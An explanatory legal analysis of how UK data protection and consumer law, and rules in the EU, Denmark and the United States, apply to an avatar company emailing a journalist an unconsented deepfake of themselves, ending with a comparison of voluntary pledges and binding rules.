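Much of the law on faked images deals with the harm done when other people see them, so a fake sent only to the person it depicts is a hard case. For example, a British company that sells avatar software, or a PR agency working for it, might copy a named journalist's portrait from a public web page. It might then make a video in which the journalist, fully clothed, appears to introduce the software, and email it only to the journalist. In *Mimetic AI Systems*, Bukingolts (2025) sorts impersonations by who makes them, whom they imitate and who sees them, and includes a category for imitations made for their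 own subjects to watch.

The example resembles the TechCrunch pitch, whose details are only partly known. No court or regulator is known to have ruled against Yepic AI over the pitch.

### No general right in one's own image

British law gives people no general right to control their own image. Victims rely instead on the law of data protection, misuse of private information, defamation and harassment, according to *Deepfakes & Data Protection*, a guide by the law firm Nelsons.

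Most of these fit the example badly. Defamation requires the maker to publish the statement to someone other than its subject. Harassment requires repeated conduct, and one email is unlikely to qualify. A claim for misuse of private information would be weak because the portrait was public and the words were harmless. Copyright might protect the portrait, but the photographer or an employer often owns the copyright, so the journalist may have no claim.

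The intimate-image offences don't cover the video either, because they apply to images that show, or appear to show, someone nude or in a sexual or similarly private situation. Excello Law's *Jon Belcher calls for action on deepfakes and data misuse* describes a newer offence of creating "purported intimate images" of adults without consent, which the government accelerated after a public outcry. That offence did not exist in October 2023, and in December 2026 it still doesn't cover a video like this one, which shows a clothed journalist talking about software.

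### Data protection law

Data protection law is the journalist's best legal option. The main statute, the UK GDPR, was in force in October 2023 and still is in December 2026. Parliament amended it in 2025 but kept the requirement that organisations have a lawful basis (a reason the law recognises) for using personal data.

Browne Jacobson's *Legal issues with deepfakes* explains that a recognisable photograph is personal data, and so is a deepfake that identifies someone. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), states in *Synthetic media and its identification and detection* that data protection law applies whenever someone uses personal information to develop or run a model that makes synthetic media. People acting for purely personal reasons may fall outside these rules, but a company advertising its product does not, so it has duties from the moment it uses the portrait,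 even if it never sends the video.

Consent is one lawful basis for using personal data, but the journalist has not given it. The only other basis that plausibly fits is "legitimate interests". To rely on it, the company must have a genuine interest and show that using the data is necessary for that interest and that the journalist's own interests do not outweigh it.

The company has a genuine interest in winning publicity. It would be harder to show that the deepfake was necessary, because the company could demonstrate its software on somebody who had agreed. When the two sides' interests are weighed, the company can argue that the words were harmless and only one person saw the deepfake, while the journalist can argue that they never authorised the speech. The company would probably lose, but a regulator or court could weigh these points differently.

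The company must also tell the journalist that it is using their data and on what basis, no later than when it first contacts them. A surprise video without that explanation would probably break this rule even if the company had a lawful basis.

Stricter rules apply to biometric data used to identify people. The guide from Nelsons says faces and voices often count as biometric data, but the law firm Mills & Reeve quotes a passage in the legislation saying that photographs count only when they are processed by technical means that allow unique identification. Software that animates a mouth may map the face without identifying anyone, so the stricter rules may well not apply. If they did, the company might argue that the journalist had "manifestly" made the data public. That argument would meet only the extra condition for biometric data, and the company would still need a lawful basis.

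The journalist can complain to the ICO or sue for compensation, including for distress, but neither is quick or certain. Excello Law's article calls the regulatory response to deepfake tools at Elon Musk's company X "sluggish". When the article appeared, the ICO had issued only a brief statement that it had contacted X.

### When breaking a pledge misleads consumers

Consumer law can give a company's public promise some legal force. In October 2023, *The Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008* prohibited a trader from breaking a commitment in a code of conduct if the trader had told consumers that it was bound by the code. The ban applied only if the commitment was firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, and the breach was likely to make the average consumer take a decision, such as buying a product, that they would not otherwise have taken.

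The surviving wording of Yepic AI's consent rule is fairly firm because it requires a video of consent. The rule is also legally verifiable because an enforcer could ask to see the video, though the public cannot. The "strict screening process" on the company's ethics page would be much harder to enforce because the page sets no standard that a video must pass.

It is less clear whether one company's help page counts as a code of conduct. The 2008 Regulations define a code as rules for "traders who undertake to be bound by it", which suggests that several firms can join it. But under the Regulations, a single trader can also be responsible for writing a code.

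An enforcer might not need to settle that point, because the Regulations separately banned false information about "the extent of the trader's commitments". A company that advertised a consent rule it did not intend to apply could break this ban even if it had no code. One unauthorised video would not prove that the pledge was false when the company published it.

The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* replaced these rules on 6 April 2025, but the older Regulations still govern anything a trader did before that date, including a pitch sent in October 2023. The *Technical note* (2025) from the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's main consumer enforcer, sets out the changes. The trader must now have claimed to comply with the code, and the requirement it broke must have left it no discretion. A company that reserves the right to change an exception at any time, as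 Yepic AI does on its ethics page, could argue that it kept some discretion.

Enforcement became stronger at the same time, because the CMA can now decide for itself that a practice is unfair, subject to appeal. Previously only a court could do this. *What businesses need to know about unfair commercial practices*, a government guide, gives the maximum fine as 10% of worldwide turnover. Breaking a code is not a criminal offence under the 2024 Act, but misleading consumers with false information can be.

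Neither set of rules helps the journalist much, because both protect consumers, meaning people acting wholly or mainly outside their business. A journalist reading a pitch at work is not a consumer. The rules would matter if, for example, someone bought the software for private use because they trusted the consent pledge. The CMA or a local trading standards authority could then act over the misleading promise, but the journalist could not bring the case.

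### Responsibility for an agency's work

Under data protection law, responsibility depends on who decided to use the photo. The ICO's *Previously asked questions* covers businesses that hire an outside AI developer. The business remains the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and a developer that follows its instructions is a "processor". A developer that uses the data for its own reasons becomes a controller too, alone or jointly with the business.

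The same test applies to a PR agency. If the company asked for a personalised video of the journalist, the company is the controller and needs a lawful basis. If the agency thought of the video and made it without instructions, the agency needs its own. The company might still share responsibility if it approved the plan.

If the agency used Yepic AI's online service, the company's systems processed the portrait. The company would then be at least a processor for its own agency, with duties such as keeping the data secure. The chief executive's statement that his team had not made the video therefore leaves the legal question open, because he did not say who decided to make it or on whose instructions it was made.

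Consumer law makes it harder for a company to blame its agency. Under the 2008 Regulations and the 2024 Act, a business is a trader whether it acts itself or through someone else, and so is a person acting on its behalf. A company prosecuted under the 2024 Act can argue that another person caused the offence, but it must also prove that it took all reasonable precautions. A written consent rule in the agency's contract and a record of who approved each demonstration video would help the company prove this.

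### Rules in the EU, Denmark and the United States

Other jurisdictions have written rules specifically for deepfakes. They differ in whether they require consent, a label or removal.

| Rule | What it requires | Who can enforce it | Would it reach the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | A label | National authorities | Only with a link to the EU |
| Danish bill | Consent before sharing; removal | The person shown, through the courts | Probably not |
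| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Consent | Mainly the person shown, through the courts | Probably not |
| US NO FAKES bill | Consent; removal | Mainly the person shown, through the courts | Probably not |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Those who use a generator to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. Under the Act as passed in 2024, both duties start on 2 August 2026, so neither applied in October 2023. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed giving suppliers of generators already on the market more time to meet the marking duty. A British company can fall under the Act if it sells its software in the EU or if people there use the output. But it could comply by labelling the journalist's video as AI-made, without asking for the journalist's consent.

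Denmark's proposal is closer to a consent pledge. On 8 October 2026, culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced a bill to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of people without their consent. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that she also wanted platforms to remove such imitations quickly. Parliament still had to approve the bill, as The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) noted. Stampe hoped it would take effect at the new year, so even on her timetable it would not apply in early December 2026.

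Stampe told reporters that someone had turned a picture from her own profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She considered this a violation even if the video was labelled as satire. But the bill would probably not help the TechCrunch journalist. A 2025 agreement between Danish parties, published by the culture ministry (Kulturministeriet), aimed the protection at sharing, and emailing a deepfake to the person it shows hardly counts as sharing. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* reports that under an earlier draft, a court could order removal, but the injured person had to bring the case and the offender faced no criminal penalty.

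Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, added protection against voice cloning to an older state law on names and likenesses. Its advertising rule covers uses directed at someone other than the person shown, so it probably would not cover a video sent only to its subject. The NO FAKES Act, still a bill when Bukingolts wrote in 2025, would create a federal right over digital replicas. It focuses on replicas that people distribute or make available to the public, so it also fits the example poorly. Neither measure was law in October 2023, although some states, including California, already let people sue over advertising that used their likeness without permission.

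### Voluntary and binding rules

The first argument for voluntary rules is speed, because a company can add a consent check as soon as its engineers have built one. In Denmark, by contrast, parties agreed on new legal protection in June 2025, an early draft had a starting date of July 2026, and the minister did not introduce the bill until that October.

Voluntary rules are also easier to adapt, because a company can rewrite them whenever it launches a new product. But a broadly worded statute can cover new products too. The UK GDPR took its main rules from an EU law adopted in 2016, before companies sold talking photo avatars. It covers these avatars because it regulates the use of personal data, whatever the software.

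Satire poses a more serious problem for binding rules. The Danish bill allows satire, parody and political criticism, except for misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The think tank Justitia had objected to similar wording in an earlier draft. According to a parliamentary question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, it was concerned that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", which could leave satirists unsure what they may publish. Stampe accepted that the line would be hard to draw and wanted the courts to draw it.

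An avatar company also has to draw that line, usually in private. It may approve a joke about a politician it dislikes and refuse one about an important customer, without giving reasons. Courts are slower, but they hear both sides and publish decisions that satirists can consult.

The main objection to voluntary rules is that nobody outside the company can enforce them. A company can withdraw its promise or decide that a particular video is an exception, and the person in the video has no right of appeal. Consumer law helps a little, because a regulator can act on a promise that misleads customers, but it doesn't let the person in the video enforce the promise.

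A pledge can still be stricter than the law. Making the video of the journalist clearly broke a promise never to make deepfakes without consent, but the company could argue that data protection law did not require consent. If legislators replaced pledges with the narrower rules in Denmark's bill, a company could make such videos without consent as long as it did not share them.

Companies could keep the stricter standard and let somebody else enforce it. British advertising has a similar arrangement. CAP's *Amendments to the Advertising Codes* (2025) describes the Committee of Advertising Practice as a self-regulatory body that writes and enforces a code for non-broadcast advertising. Avatar companies could agree on a code that requires a reviewer to match a consent video to the source picture before the software generates anything, including the companies' own publicity. This rule would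 leave no discretion and produce records that an outsider could check. A company that told consumers it followed the code but ignored it would risk action by the CMA.
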